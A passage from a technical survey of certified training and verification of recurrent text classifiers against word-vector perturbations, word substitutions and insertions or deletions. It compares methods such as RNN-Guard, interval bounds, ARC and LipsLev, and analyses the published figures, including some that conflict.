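| Toxic comments, plain, 32 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 38.44 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 76.41 |
| Toxic comments, plain, 64 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 11.17 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 78.48 |
| Yelp, LSTM, 32 | 0.00 | 13.99 | 29.58 | 0.01 | – | 66.39 |
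| Yelp, LSTM, 64 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.00 | – | 67.68 |
| Yelp, GRU, 32 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 66.93 |
| Yelp, GRU, 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 67.65 |

RNN-Guard has the highest figure in every row. Its smallest lead over the next best method is 15.47 percentage points, for the smaller plain network on film reviews. Zhang and colleagues also varied the test radius, up to 0.06 for film reviews and 0.1 for toxic comments, and found RNN-Guard ahead in almost every case.

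However, these figures come from InterZono, whose bounds RNN-Guard tightens during training. Networks adapt to the bound used to train them (see the previous section), so the comparison puts networks trained in other ways at a disadvantage. The near-zero figures for PGD training may mostly reflect loose bounds.

Among networks trained with PGD, the wider ones seem to be harder to certify without being easier to attack. On film reviews, the plain network with 32 units has a certified accuracy of 49.82%, and the one with 64 units has only 9.04%. Under the strongest attack, however, the smaller network's accuracy is 29.54% and the larger's is 43.40%. On Yelp, certified accuracy falls from 29.58% for the narrower LSTM to 0.42% for the wider one, while accuracy under PGD rises slightly, from 71.43% to 72.47%.

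Gates also make certification harder. The 32-unit LSTM trained with PGD on film reviews has a certified accuracy of 0.65%, even though the attacker can change only a sixth as many numbers per word as in the plain network.

### Why training against one altered frame does so little

Zhang and colleagues regard POPQORN+ and Cert-RNN as one-frame defences and attribute their low scores to the size of the perturbation sets. If each of 20 frames had ten possible versions, there would be about 200 ways to alter one frame and 10²⁰ ways to alter them all. However, how the changes add up matters more than the number of altered inputs. If 20 words have equal, additive effects on the margin, a label that is safe when any one word changes by up to 0.03 is safe when all the words change only if they change by up to 0.0015 each.

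Training against one altered frame may also do nothing to reduce the total effect of altering every frame. In the three-frame example from the first section, the last frame has the largest effect on the final state. The worst one-frame change lowers that state from 0.2 to 0.1 for any carry-over factor a between 0 and 1, so the one-frame certified loss has zero gradient with respect to a. Training on the all-frame loss does reduce a.

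The low scores are also unsurprising given earlier results from Du and colleagues. Plain 32-unit networks trained with Cert-RNN had an average certified radius of 0.0224 on film reviews and 0.0436 on toxic comments when only one word was altered. Zhang and colleagues used larger radii than either of these and allowed every word to change, though the two papers may scale their word vectors differently.

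Du and colleagues had also compared adversarial and certified training for one altered word. Even in this easier setting, FGSM training raised the average certified radius on toxic comments from 0.0205 to only 0.0258 and PGD training to 0.0238, while IBP training doubled it.

Still, POPQORN+ and Cert-RNN do worse in the newer experiment than this explanation predicts. Training against one altered word should give a little protection against changes to all of them, or at least do no harm. When PGD could alter every word, however, POPQORN+ networks were less accurate than ordinarily trained networks in ten of twelve cases, and Cert-RNN networks were less accurate in all six cases where training finished. For the 32-unit plain network on film reviews, accuracy was 26.46% with ordinary training, 4.45% with POPQORN+ and 1.69% with Cert-RNN.

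It is also unclear how closely POPQORN+ resembles POPQORN. One pass through the film reviews with the 32-unit LSTM took 461 seconds, or about 12 milliseconds per review. Du and colleagues reported that the original POPQORN needed more than 24 hours to certify an LSTM on their text data, even for a single word. Zhang and colleagues must have simplified it considerably, but they say only that they modified it for training.

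The original POPQORN bounds of Ko and colleagues also don't require perturbations to be limited to one frame, so one could train on them for changes to every frame. The low scores of POPQORN+ don't show how well that would work.

### Accuracy under attack

Adversarial training looks much better when the test is an attack. The next table shows accuracy in percent when PGD can alter every word.

| Network | Ordinary | FGSM | PGD | RNN-Guard |
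|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, plain, 32 units | 26.46 | 50.89 | 67.00 | 65.68 |
| Film reviews, plain, 64 | 27.21 | 44.17 | 67.28 | 65.09 |
| Film reviews, LSTM, 32 | 44.70 | 62.23 | 62.14 | 67.61 |
| Film reviews, LSTM, 64 | 48.44 | 56.01 | 59.99 | 66.43 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 32 | 47.18 | 64.87 | 64.56 | 67.14 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 64 | 51.83 | 58.69 | 63.08 | 68.05 |
| Toxic comments, plain, 32 | 12.58 | 23.67 | 82.70 | 78.55 |
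| Toxic comments, plain, 64 | 26.72 | 57.50 | 81.95 | 81.13 |
| Yelp, LSTM, 32 | 13.37 | 70.75 | 71.43 | 68.53 |
| Yelp, LSTM, 64 | 33.55 | 71.75 | 72.47 | 69.99 |
| Yelp, GRU, 32 | 13.34 | 69.72 | 69.25 | 68.64 |
| Yelp, GRU, 64 | 26.56 | 71.59 | 72.12 | 69.90 |

PGD training beats RNN-Guard on eight of the twelve networks, by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even FGSM training, which takes far less computation, beats RNN-Guard on all four Yelp networks. RNN-Guard wins only on the LSTMs and GRUs for film reviews.

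A network trained on PGD's altered inputs may have learned to resist PGD in particular, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with A³, the stronger attack mentioned in the first section. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced A³, which searches for the combination of attack methods that works best against a given defence. In the original tests on 24 defended models, for ten of them A³ found 3.0% to 50.8% more harmful inputs than AutoAttack, a standard automatic attack.

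The stronger attack, A³, changes the ranking. The next table shows accuracy under A³ in percent. The attack timed out on Yelp, so Zhang and colleagues report results for only eight networks.

| Network | Ordinary | FGSM | PGD | RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, plain, 32 units | 6.25 | 20.47 | 29.54 | 61.37 |
| Film reviews, plain, 64 | 5.07 | 20.87 | 43.40 | 62.12 |
| Film reviews, LSTM, 32 | 30.32 | 54.26 | 46.89 | 56.80 |
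| Film reviews, LSTM, 64 | 36.59 | 41.28 | 45.30 | 55.89 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 32 | 42.60 | 51.78 | 54.02 | 57.94 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 64 | 44.92 | 33.42 | 51.95 | 58.85 |
| Toxic comments, plain, 32 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 26.40 | 36.56 |
| Toxic comments, plain, 64 | 0.15 | 1.32 | 18.35 | 42.96 |

RNN-Guard now leads on all eight. The PGD-trained plain network with 32 units falls from 67.00% to 29.54% on film reviews and from 82.70% to 26.40% on toxic comments. But on the LSTMs and GRUs, RNN-Guard beats the best adversarial training by only 2.5 to 10.6 percentage points, compared with more than 60 points in certified accuracy. The practical benefit of certified training for these networks may be modest, even if it greatly increases the accuracy one can prove.

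### Training time

The table gives the time per pass through the training data for the 32-unit networks, except plain networks and LSTMs on film reviews, whose times are in the section on tighter bounds.

| Training method | Film reviews, GRU | Toxic comments, plain | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.0 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| FGSM | 19.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 6.1 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
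| PGD | 2.1 minutes | 17.0 seconds | 42 minutes | 35 minutes |
| POPQORN+ | 7.4 minutes | 51.2 seconds | 2.3 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Cert-RNN | 3.4 hours | 90.1 seconds | failed | failed |
| RNN-Guard | 39 minutes | 14.8 seconds | 12.8 hours | 9.3 hours |

RNN-Guard takes 16 to 24 times as long as PGD training on LSTMs and GRUs, but about as long on plain networks. Training the smaller LSTM with RNN-Guard for ten passes through Yelp would take more than five days on the single graphics card that the researchers used. The extra computation happens only in training, so the finished network runs as fast as any other of its size.

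### Figures that cannot all be right

As the first section states, certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack. The certified accuracy given for RNN-Guard is no higher than its accuracy under PGD, but it is higher than its accuracy under A³, which violates this rule.

| RNN-Guard network | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under A³ | Excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, plain, 32 units | 65.29% | 61.37% | 3.92 |
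| Film reviews, plain, 64 | 64.05% | 62.12% | 1.93 |
| Film reviews, LSTM, 32 | 65.29% | 56.80% | 8.49 |
| Film reviews, LSTM, 64 | 63.85% | 55.89% | 7.96 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 32 | 64.58% | 57.94% | 6.64 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 64 | 64.97% | 58.85% | 6.12 |
| Toxic comments, plain, 32 | 76.41% | 36.56% | 39.85 |
| Toxic comments, plain, 64 | 78.48% | 42.96% | 35.52 |

The figures for the 32-unit plain networks trained with PGD also conflict, by 20.28 points on film reviews and 12.04 points on toxic comments. The figures for three other methods conflict slightly on the 32-unit toxic comment network, where certified accuracy is 0.23% to 0.51% and accuracy under A³ is 0.00% or 0.07%. In total, 13 of the 46 pairs of figures conflict.

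The stated settings don't explain this. Zhang and colleagues write that only the attack changed, and they give a radius of 0.03 for the A³ test on film reviews. They don't restate the radius for toxic comments.

The test inputs probably differed, because the attack seems to have used half as many comments as the certification. Every certified accuracy for toxic comments corresponds to a whole number of comments out of 2,560, and every accuracy under A³ to a whole number out of 1,280, rounded down. For the smaller RNN-Guard network, 76.41% is 1,956 of 2,560, and 36.56% is 468 of 1,280.

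But this cannot explain the largest conflicts. If the 1,280 comments were among the 2,560, at most 604 of them had no proof, while the network got 812 wrong under attack, so at least 208 would have both a valid-looking proof and a successful attack. For the larger network, the minimum is 179. If the comments came from elsewhere in the dataset, chance would usually change the percentage by only a few points.

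One possible cause is that the attack exceeded the allowed radius. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt A³, a tool designed for image classifiers, to word vectors, and they normalise those vectors before training. If normalisation divides each coordinate by a typical spread of 0.4, a limit of 0.05 applied before this step would allow changes of up to 0.125 in the network's input. Accidentally keeping the limits from A³'s original tests would not have had this effect, because those limits, 4/255 and 8/255, are smaller than 0.05.

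Another possibility is that some of the proofs are invalid. The printed formula for the box that InterZono places around the output of tanh uses the limits of the input, but a sound box needs tanh of those limits. For an input between 1 and 2, tanh lies between 0.762 and 0.964, but the printed formula gives a box from 1 to 2. This box would overlap the zonotope's range from 1.000 to 1.007, which contains none of the true values. The corresponding formula for products of gates is correct, so this may be only a misprint, but a program that followed the printed formula would produce false proofs.

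The two explanations lead to very different estimates of true robust accuracy:

| Network | If the proofs are valid and A³ exceeded the radius | If A³ stayed within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM, 32 units, RNN-Guard | 65.29% to 67.61% | At most 56.80% |
| Film reviews, plain, 32, PGD training | 49.82% to 67.00% | At most 29.54% |
| Toxic comments, plain, 32, RNN-Guard | 76.41% to 78.55% | At most 36.56% |

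The uncertainty also affects the results for adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues treat the PGD-trained network's fall to 29.54% as evidence that PGD training gives unreliable protection. But if their proofs are valid, the attack must have exceeded the radius. The figures for this network therefore cannot support both their certified accuracy claims and their criticism of PGD training.

RNN-Guard's lead under A³ depends less on which explanation is right. If the tool exceeded the radius by the same amount for every network, the results would still show which networks best resist changes, but at radii somewhat larger than 0.03 or 0.05.

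A single comment with both a proof and a successful attack would be enough to resolve the conflict. If every altered number is within 0.05 of its original value, the proof is wrong. Otherwise, the attack exceeded the allowed change. The paper doesn't link to its code, so an outsider would probably have to retrain the networks to check this.

### Whether RNN-Guard was first

In September 2019, Jia and colleagues trained LSTMs on interval bounds that allow for every word being replaced at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, which came out the same month, also used interval bounds against substitutions. More than three years later, Zhang and colleagues presented RNN-Guard as the first certified training method against attacks on several frames, which is incorrect as worded given Jia and colleagues' work. They cite neither earlier paper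 and describe extending their kind of bound to discrete changes of words and characters as an open problem.

RNN-Guard's perturbation set differs from the one in the 2019 work, where the attacker must choose from a list of replacement words. In RNN-Guard, the attacker can move each word vector in any direction, up to the same radius. It may be correct to make the narrower claim that RNN-Guard was the first certified training for recurrent networks against changes of this kind to every frame. But the technical difference is smaller than it seems, because Jia and colleagues also put a box around each word's possible vectors and carry all the boxes through the LSTM together.

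RNN-Guard's claim to be the first verifier for such changes is even weaker, because POPQORN, Cert-RNN and PROVER had already been tested on changes to all frames. Tianyu Du and Shouling Ji co-wrote both the Cert-RNN and RNN-Guard papers.

### Later comparisons

Nobody appears to have repeated the training experiment. Lin and colleagues tested RNN-Guard only as a verifier, on networks not trained with it, and it never certified more inputs than PROVER. For LSTMs that read images in four frames, at a radius of 0.012, RNN-Guard certified 53% of images with 64 units and 62% with 128, compared with 81% and 86% for PROVER. On a set of spoken commands, at the smallest perturbation, RNN-Guard certified 20% and PROVER 44%. However, two of RNN-Guard's running times on that set, 57.12 and 59.27, also appear in the results for film reviews, which adds to the earlier doubts about RNN-Guard's figures in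 that paper. Lin and Hong also worked on verification, and their splitting method has no counterpart in training yet.

If the image results are right, PROVER might certify many more inputs for the PGD-trained LSTMs than InterZono did, and so narrow the gap between adversarial and certified training. A new comparison would also need a network trained with plain IBP, which is far faster than RNN-Guard on LSTMs. No published result shows whether RNN-Guard's tighter bounds produce a better network.

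## Replacing, inserting and deleting words

The attacker in the previous section could add small amounts to every word vector, even if the result matched no real word. An attacker who can only edit the text has fewer options, but the changes can be large. Replacing a word may change its vector a lot, and deleting one shifts every later word. Interval bounds handle replacements with little extra work. Insertions and deletions need a different method, and few existing methods for them apply to recurrent networks.

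### A box around each word and its substitutes

Jia and colleagues give each word a list of up to eight substitutes, which are its nearest neighbors in a set of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart. At test time, a language model removes substitutes that make the surrounding text much less likely. Training uses the full lists, so it covers more changes than the test does.

The attacker may replace any number of words, so the options for each word multiply. A review with 52 replaceable words and four options for each has about 2 × 10³¹ versions. The film reviews in the dataset have a median of 10³¹ versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹, so nobody can try them all.

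Giving interchangeable words the same vector would make replacements harmless, but the lists of substitutes overlap. Linking each word to its substitutes, then to their substitutes, and so on, puts 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Jia and colleagues instead draw the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and all its substitutes. For coordinate k of position t, the interval runs from

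the lowest value of s_k to the highest value of s_k, over all vectors s in the list for position t, including the original word.

Doing this at every position gives a set like the all-frame set S₂, but with widths that differ between words and coordinates. A word without substitutes has zero width. The interval rules from the section on passing intervals through a recurrent network then apply unchanged, and a proof for the boxes covers every combination of substitutes.

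The boxes also contain many vectors that match no word. Suppose "film", "movie" and "picture" have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The smallest box containing them is a square that includes the corner (1, 3), which matches none of the words. A layer that turns (p, q) into ((p + q)/2, (p − q)/2) moves the words to (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the smallest box around these is the line segment from (1, 0) to (3, 0). If we draw the box before applying the layer, the second coordinate ranges from −1 to 1.

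Drawing the box around a word's substitutes after a layer is never worse than drawing it before, because the lowest value of a weighted sum over the substitutes cannot be below its lowest value over a box that contains them. This method works only while the network is still processing each word separately. Jia and colleagues therefore put a learned layer between ready-made 300-number word vectors and the box, and certified training adjusts the layer so that substitutes fit into narrow boxes. After certified training of a convolutional network (one that applies the same filters to every short stretch of text), the layer had narrowed the boxes for 78.2% of words with substitutes, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training. Without the layer, or with the box drawn before it, this network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on development data, whereas the full model reached 72.5%.

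### Results for replaced words

The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 film reviews. The genetic attack keeps a population of 60 altered reviews and mutates and combines them for 40 rounds. Data augmentation adds four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data.

| Training | Network | Under the genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Averaged word vectors | 9.6 | 0.8 |
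| Ordinary | Convolutional | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Data augmentation | Averaged word vectors | 34.6 | 3.5 |
| Data augmentation | Convolutional | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Data augmentation | LSTM | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Certified | Averaged word vectors | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| Certified | Convolutional | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Certified | LSTM | 64.7 | 63.0 |

These figures come from the preprint. Its abstract gives accuracies under attack of 8% for ordinary training and 35% for data augmentation. In the published abstract, Jia and colleagues give 12% and 41%. The figure for certified training is 75% in both.

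Certified training nearly doubles the LSTM's accuracy under attack compared with data augmentation, and the LSTM's true robust accuracy then lies between 63.0% and 64.7%. But the LSTM does worse than a network that averages the word vectors and ignores their order. Jia and colleagues suggest that bounds may be loose along an LSTM's long chain of calculations. The two figures differ by only 1.7 points, so loose bounds in the final check can explain little of the LSTM's deficit, though they may have done more harm during training. This LSTM also reads the text in both directions and averages its states over all positions, which gives each word a shorter path to the output than it would have if the network used only the final state.

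An LSTM can still do better than averaged word vectors where word order matters. The LSTM had 100% certified accuracy on the word-matching task described earlier, which averaged word vectors cannot solve.

After certified training, the attack on the convolutional network either found an error by changing a couple of words or found none. Accumulating many small changes almost never helped, although it worked well against the other networks. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

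The guarantee depends on the quality of the substitution lists, and the substitutes do not always keep the meaning. Some of the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print replace "worst" with "toughest", or "badly written" with "desperately written". The lists also limit which words a network can safely rely on. Words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary have no substitutes, so a network could raise its certified accuracy just by basing its decisions on them. The researchers deleted all such words to prevent this.

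### Limiting the number of replaced words

Rewriting most of a review is easier to notice than changing two words. Limiting the attacker to δ replacements makes the perturbation set much smaller, but boxes at every position don't enforce this limit, because they include inputs in which all the words change at once.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, uses a different shape. Start with the original text x and every text p that differs from it by one replacement. Move each p away from x until it is δ times as far:

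x + δ(p − x).

The set whose corners are x and these points contains every text with up to δ replacements. For example, when δ = 2, a text with two replacements lies halfway between two of the corners. The method computes the first layer's output at each corner, takes the lowest and highest values, and propagates the resulting intervals through the remaining layers.

Suppose a text has three replaceable words, and the worst substitutes for them lower a first-layer value, computed before any nonlinear function, by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows how far each method assumes that value can fall.

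| Replacements allowed | Stretched set | Box at every position | True largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The stretched set multiplies the largest single effect by δ, while the boxes add up all the effects. The stretched set therefore works best for a few changes in a long text.

The stretched set used by Huang and colleagues does not suit a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time. At any single position, the set is wider than the plain box because it reaches δ times as far from the original word as the substitutes do. The limit on the number of substitutions helps only if the first bounds are computed after a step that combines the whole text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, note that Huang and colleagues compute their bounds after the pooling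 layer, which is such a step. Huang and colleagues tested only convolutional and fully connected networks.

The perturbation sets were small enough to check exhaustively, which gives the true robust accuracy. The table shows results in percent for up to three changes in film-review sentences and up to two in news articles. The typos replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The HotFlip attack uses gradients to estimate which replacements do the most harm, and the adversarial training also used it.

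| Data and changes | Adversarial training, under HotFlip | Adversarial training, true | Certified training, under HotFlip | Certified training, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, typos | 74.9 | 25.8 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews, synonyms | 76.8 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| News, typos | 85.5 | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

The benefit of certified training depends on the size of the perturbation set. With three typos, a sentence has up to 1,436,026 versions, and HotFlip missed most of the adversarially trained network's weaknesses. With three synonym substitutions, a sentence has at most 5,136 versions, and certified and adversarial training differ by only 1.9 points.

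### An exact limit for linear bounds

Linear relaxations can use the limit more precisely, and they work for recurrent networks. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, introduced auto_LiRPA, software that derives linear bounds automatically for networks built from standard operations. For any version of a text, with word vectors x₁, …, xₙ, such a bound has the form

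margin ≥ C + λ₁·x₁ + … + λₙ·xₙ.

Each word contributes separately, so a short dynamic programme finds the attacker's best choice. Let g(i, j) be the lowest total for the first i words if the attacker has replaced j of them. Then g(0, 0) = C, and

g(i, j) = min[ g(i − 1, j) + λᵢ·xᵢ, g(i − 1, j − 1) + the lowest λᵢ·s over substitutes s ],

where xᵢ is now the original word. The first option keeps word i and the second replaces it. The lowest of g(n, 0), …, g(n, δ) is the guaranteed margin.

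Suppose a three-word text has C = 0, its original words contribute 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and their worst substitutes contribute 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The unaltered total is 0.5. The programme gives 0.2 for one replacement, 0 for two and −0.1 for three, so the label is provably safe against only one replacement. Subtracting the δ largest reductions from the unaltered total would give the same answers.

Xu and colleagues tested this on sentences from film reviews. Their certified training used either IBP alone or IBP followed by one backward pass with linear bounds, as in CROWN-IBP. The table shows certified accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs for certified training.

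| Network | Training | Bound used | 1 word | 2 words | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | Certified | IBP | 76.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| LSTM | Certified | IBP, then linear | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | Linear | 65.0 | 51.2 | 38.7 |
| Transformer | Certified | IBP | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer | Certified | IBP, then linear | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

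With ordinary training, the linear bounds certify 65.0% of sentences against one replaced word for the transformer and none for the LSTM. This fits the earlier evidence that recurrence makes bounds loose.

After certified training, the number of replacements hardly matters. IBP does not use the limit on replacements, so its figures are the same whatever the limit. The combined method uses the limit only in its last step, because the intervals inside the network still allow every word to change. For the LSTM, its advantage is 0.4 points, much smaller than the standard deviation between runs of about 1.5 points. For the transformer, the advantage is 0.8 points and the standard deviation is at most 0.3.

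### Why insertions and deletions are harder

Replacing a word leaves all the others in place, but deleting a word moves every later word one position earlier, and duplicating a word moves them one position later. A box for position t must then contain both the original word and its neighbor, which usually has an unrelated meaning. Lining the texts up at their ends moves this problem to the earlier words.

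Suppose the attacker may delete "to" or "the" from "to the movie", but not both. There are three possible texts, "to the movie", "the movie" and "to movie". A separate box for each position would allow "to" or "the" in the first, "the" or "movie" in the second, and "movie" or nothing in the third. Together, the boxes would allow eight combinations, including "the the movie" and "to movie movie", which are not possible texts. In a long text, one possible deletion near the start would widen the boxes at almost every position.

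### Reusing the states of partly edited texts

A recurrent network can process texts of any length, and it reaches the same state after the same opening words. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) uses both facts in a method called ARC. The user specifies which words each kind of edit applies to, what may replace them, and how many times the attacker may use it. Edits cannot overlap.

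ARC keeps a separate box of LSTM states for each starting portion of the original text and each combination of edits already used. If the last word of that portion is unedited, ARC takes the box from one word earlier and feeds in the word. If an edit replaced the last s words with t new ones, ARC takes the box from s words earlier, with one fewer edit of that kind, and feeds in the new words. Deletion has s = 1 and t = 0, while duplication has s = 1 and t = 2. If there are several ways to reach the same portion and combination, ARC keeps the smallest box that contains all the results.

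In the earlier example, "to the movie", the attacker may delete one of the first two words and may also replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". The simple recurrence hₜ = 0.8hₜ₋₁ + xₜ replaces an LSTM here, where xₜ is 0.1 for "to", 0.2 for "the", 0.5 for "movie", 0.4 for "film" and 0.6 for "movies".

| Original words read | No edits | One deletion | One replacement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
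| to | 0.1 | 0 | – | – |
| to the | 0.28 | [0.1, 0.2] | – | – |
| to the movie | 0.724 | [0.58, 0.66] | [0.624, 0.824] | [0.48, 0.76] |

The interval [0.1, 0.2] in the second row covers two possible deletions. Deleting "to" leaves "the", with a state of 0.2, and deleting "the" leaves "to", with a state of 0.1. In the last row, ARC multiplies that interval by 0.8 and adds 0.5 for "movie", or [0.4, 0.6] for its substitutes.

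The four final results together span 0.48 to 0.824. If any final state above 0.4 gives a positive label, no allowed edit can change the label. Running all nine versions separately would take 21 steps, while ARC takes seven. The number of steps ARC takes grows in proportion to the text's length, but the number of versions can grow far faster.

Both ends of the range are exact here because the recurrence is linear and its state is a single number. In an LSTM, the boxes loosen as described earlier, and merging them adds states that no text produces. But the limits on edits still apply at every step. The state for "no edits so far" remains a single point, and no new uncertainty enters after the attacker has used all the edits.

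Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni call the dynamic programme of Xu and colleagues a special case of ARC. Both methods organise the computation for replacements in the same way, but ARC stores boxes of states, while Xu and colleagues' programme stores values of a linear bound, so neither necessarily certifies everything that the other does.

### What training with ARC achieves

LSTMs trained with ARC as a loss were both easier to certify and actually more robust. The sentences were short enough to check every edited version, so the table includes true robust accuracy. All figures are percentages, and the attacker may use each kind of edit up to twice.

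| Allowed edits | Training | Under HotFlip | True | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete common words, replace | Ordinary | 71.9 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| Delete common words, replace | HotFlip | 78.7 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| Delete common words, replace | ARC | 77.8 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Duplicate, replace | Ordinary | 64.0 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
| Duplicate, replace | HotFlip | 75.9 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| Duplicate, replace | ARC | 70.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
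| Delete common words, duplicate | Ordinary | 73.7 | 65.2 | 1.2 |
| Delete common words, duplicate | HotFlip | 80.6 | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| Delete common words, duplicate | ARC | 78.6 | 74.6 | 69.4 |

ARC raises certified accuracy by 55 to 69 points over HotFlip training, but true robust accuracy by only 2.0 to 5.9 points. The other networks' near-zero certified accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how robust they are. HotFlip training gives higher accuracy under attack than ARC for all three sets of edits, even though ARC's networks are more robust in every case.

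The certificates get looser as the attacker can make more edits. For an LSTM trained against two duplications and two replacements, the gap between true and certified accuracy was 3.6 points when the attacker could use each edit once, 8.6 when it could use each twice and 12.4 when it could use each three times. With five of each, some sentences had around 10¹⁰ versions. ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set, and checking the whole set took 3.6 minutes on average.

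Using the limit during training also helps when words are only replaced. The next table compares three ways of training a bidirectional LSTM on full film reviews. ASCC is a form of adversarial training that searches among mixtures of a word's substitutes.

| Training | One replacement, certified | One replacement, true | Two replacements, certified | Two replacements, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
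| Jia and colleagues' method | 67.0% | 71.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| ASCC | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| ARC | 77.8% | 82.6% | 71.0% | 78.2% |

ARC beats the older certified method by about 10 points in true accuracy, partly because it trains against exactly one or two replacements, while the older method trains against any number. ASCC also trains against any number, and it produced the network most robust to two replacements, but none of the reviews could be certified for that network.

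ARC also achieved higher certified accuracy than the stretched set of Huang and colleagues. When up to three words in a sentence could be replaced by synonyms, an LSTM trained with ARC had a certified accuracy of 73.3% and a true robust accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 44.5% and 76.5% for the earlier convolutional network.

### Bounding some edits and searching for others

ARC's predecessor was A3T, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) introduced in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. A3T searches for harmful edits of some kinds, such as duplications, then puts boxes around the replacements still possible in each text it finds. The resulting loss can be above or below the true worst loss, much as with SABR. A3T does not certify the trained networks.

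The convolutional networks trained with A3T had true robust accuracies of 70.2% for deletions with replacements and 57.7% for duplications with replacements. ARC's LSTMs reached 77.0% and 64.0%, though the comparison is uneven because the architectures differ.

A fairer test applied A3T's idea to ARC's own LSTMs. For duplications combined with replacements, training bounded only the duplications and added examples with replaced words to the training data. This gave a true robust accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 64.0% when training bounded both kinds of edit, but it lowered certified accuracy from 55.4% to 15.9%.

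### Any edit within a given distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. Even a distance of 1 allows many versions of a text, up to 85,686 for one of the news articles that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested.

The LipsLev method avoids listing every edited version of a text. It computes an upper bound G on how much one edit can change the margin. A text with margin m is then safe against any number of edits below m/G. With m = 2.5 and G = 1, for example, two edits cannot flip the label. During training, LipsLev divides each layer by its own bound, which keeps G at 1 or less.

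The proof relies on the network being convolutional and adding up its filters' outputs over all positions. An inserted character changes the few outputs whose windows contain it and shifts the rest, which leaves the sum of the rest unchanged. In a recurrent network, the insertion can change every later state, and the proof doesn't cover that.

The guarantees are still weak. In the best result for news articles, LipsLev certified 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. Trying every edited version of each article showed that the true robust accuracy at distance 1 was 62.07%, but this took 29 seconds per article, while LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds. The researchers also adapted the interval method of Huang and colleagues to these edits. It certified 29.10% and was slower than trying every version, because it still has to run each version through the first layers.

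*AdaptDel* (2025) also gives edit-distance guarantees, by randomly deleting parts of copies of a text and classifying the results. This kind of method treats the classifier as a black box, so the classifier can be recurrent, but the certificates hold only with high probability. The next section explains how such methods work.

| Method | Edits covered | Does it apply to recurrent networks? |
|---|---|---|
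| Boxes, Jia and colleagues | Any number of replaced words | Yes, tested on LSTMs |
| Stretched set, Huang and colleagues | A limited number of replaced words or characters | No, it needs a first step that combines the whole text |
| auto_LiRPA, Xu and colleagues | A limited number of replaced words | Yes, tested on LSTMs and transformers |
| ARC | Limited numbers of user-defined edits | Yes, designed for LSTMs |
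| LipsLev | All character edits up to a given distance | No, convolutional networks only |
| *AdaptDel* | All edits up to a given distance | Yes, with a statistical guarantee |

ARC could probably fill part of the gap for LSTMs. Its users can define an edit that inserts any character after a given one, and represent the inserted character by a box containing all the character vectors. Separate proofs for one insertion, one deletion and one replacement would cover a Levenshtein distance of 1. Neither the ARC paper nor the LipsLev paper tests this, and the box for an arbitrary character might be too wide to certify much.

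## Guarantees from limited sensitivity or added noise

Two other approaches avoid carrying a set of possible values through every step of the network, as the methods so far do. One limits how far the network's outputs can move for each unit of change in its input. The other trains the network on noisy inputs and takes a majority vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of each sequence. Both usually measure a change by its Euclidean size over the whole sequence, so their guarantees cover a ball around the input instead of a box.

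### Limiting how far the outputs can move

A Lipschitz bound is a number γ such that, for any two input sequences x and x′ with outputs y and y′,

‖y − y′‖ ≤ γ‖x − x′‖.

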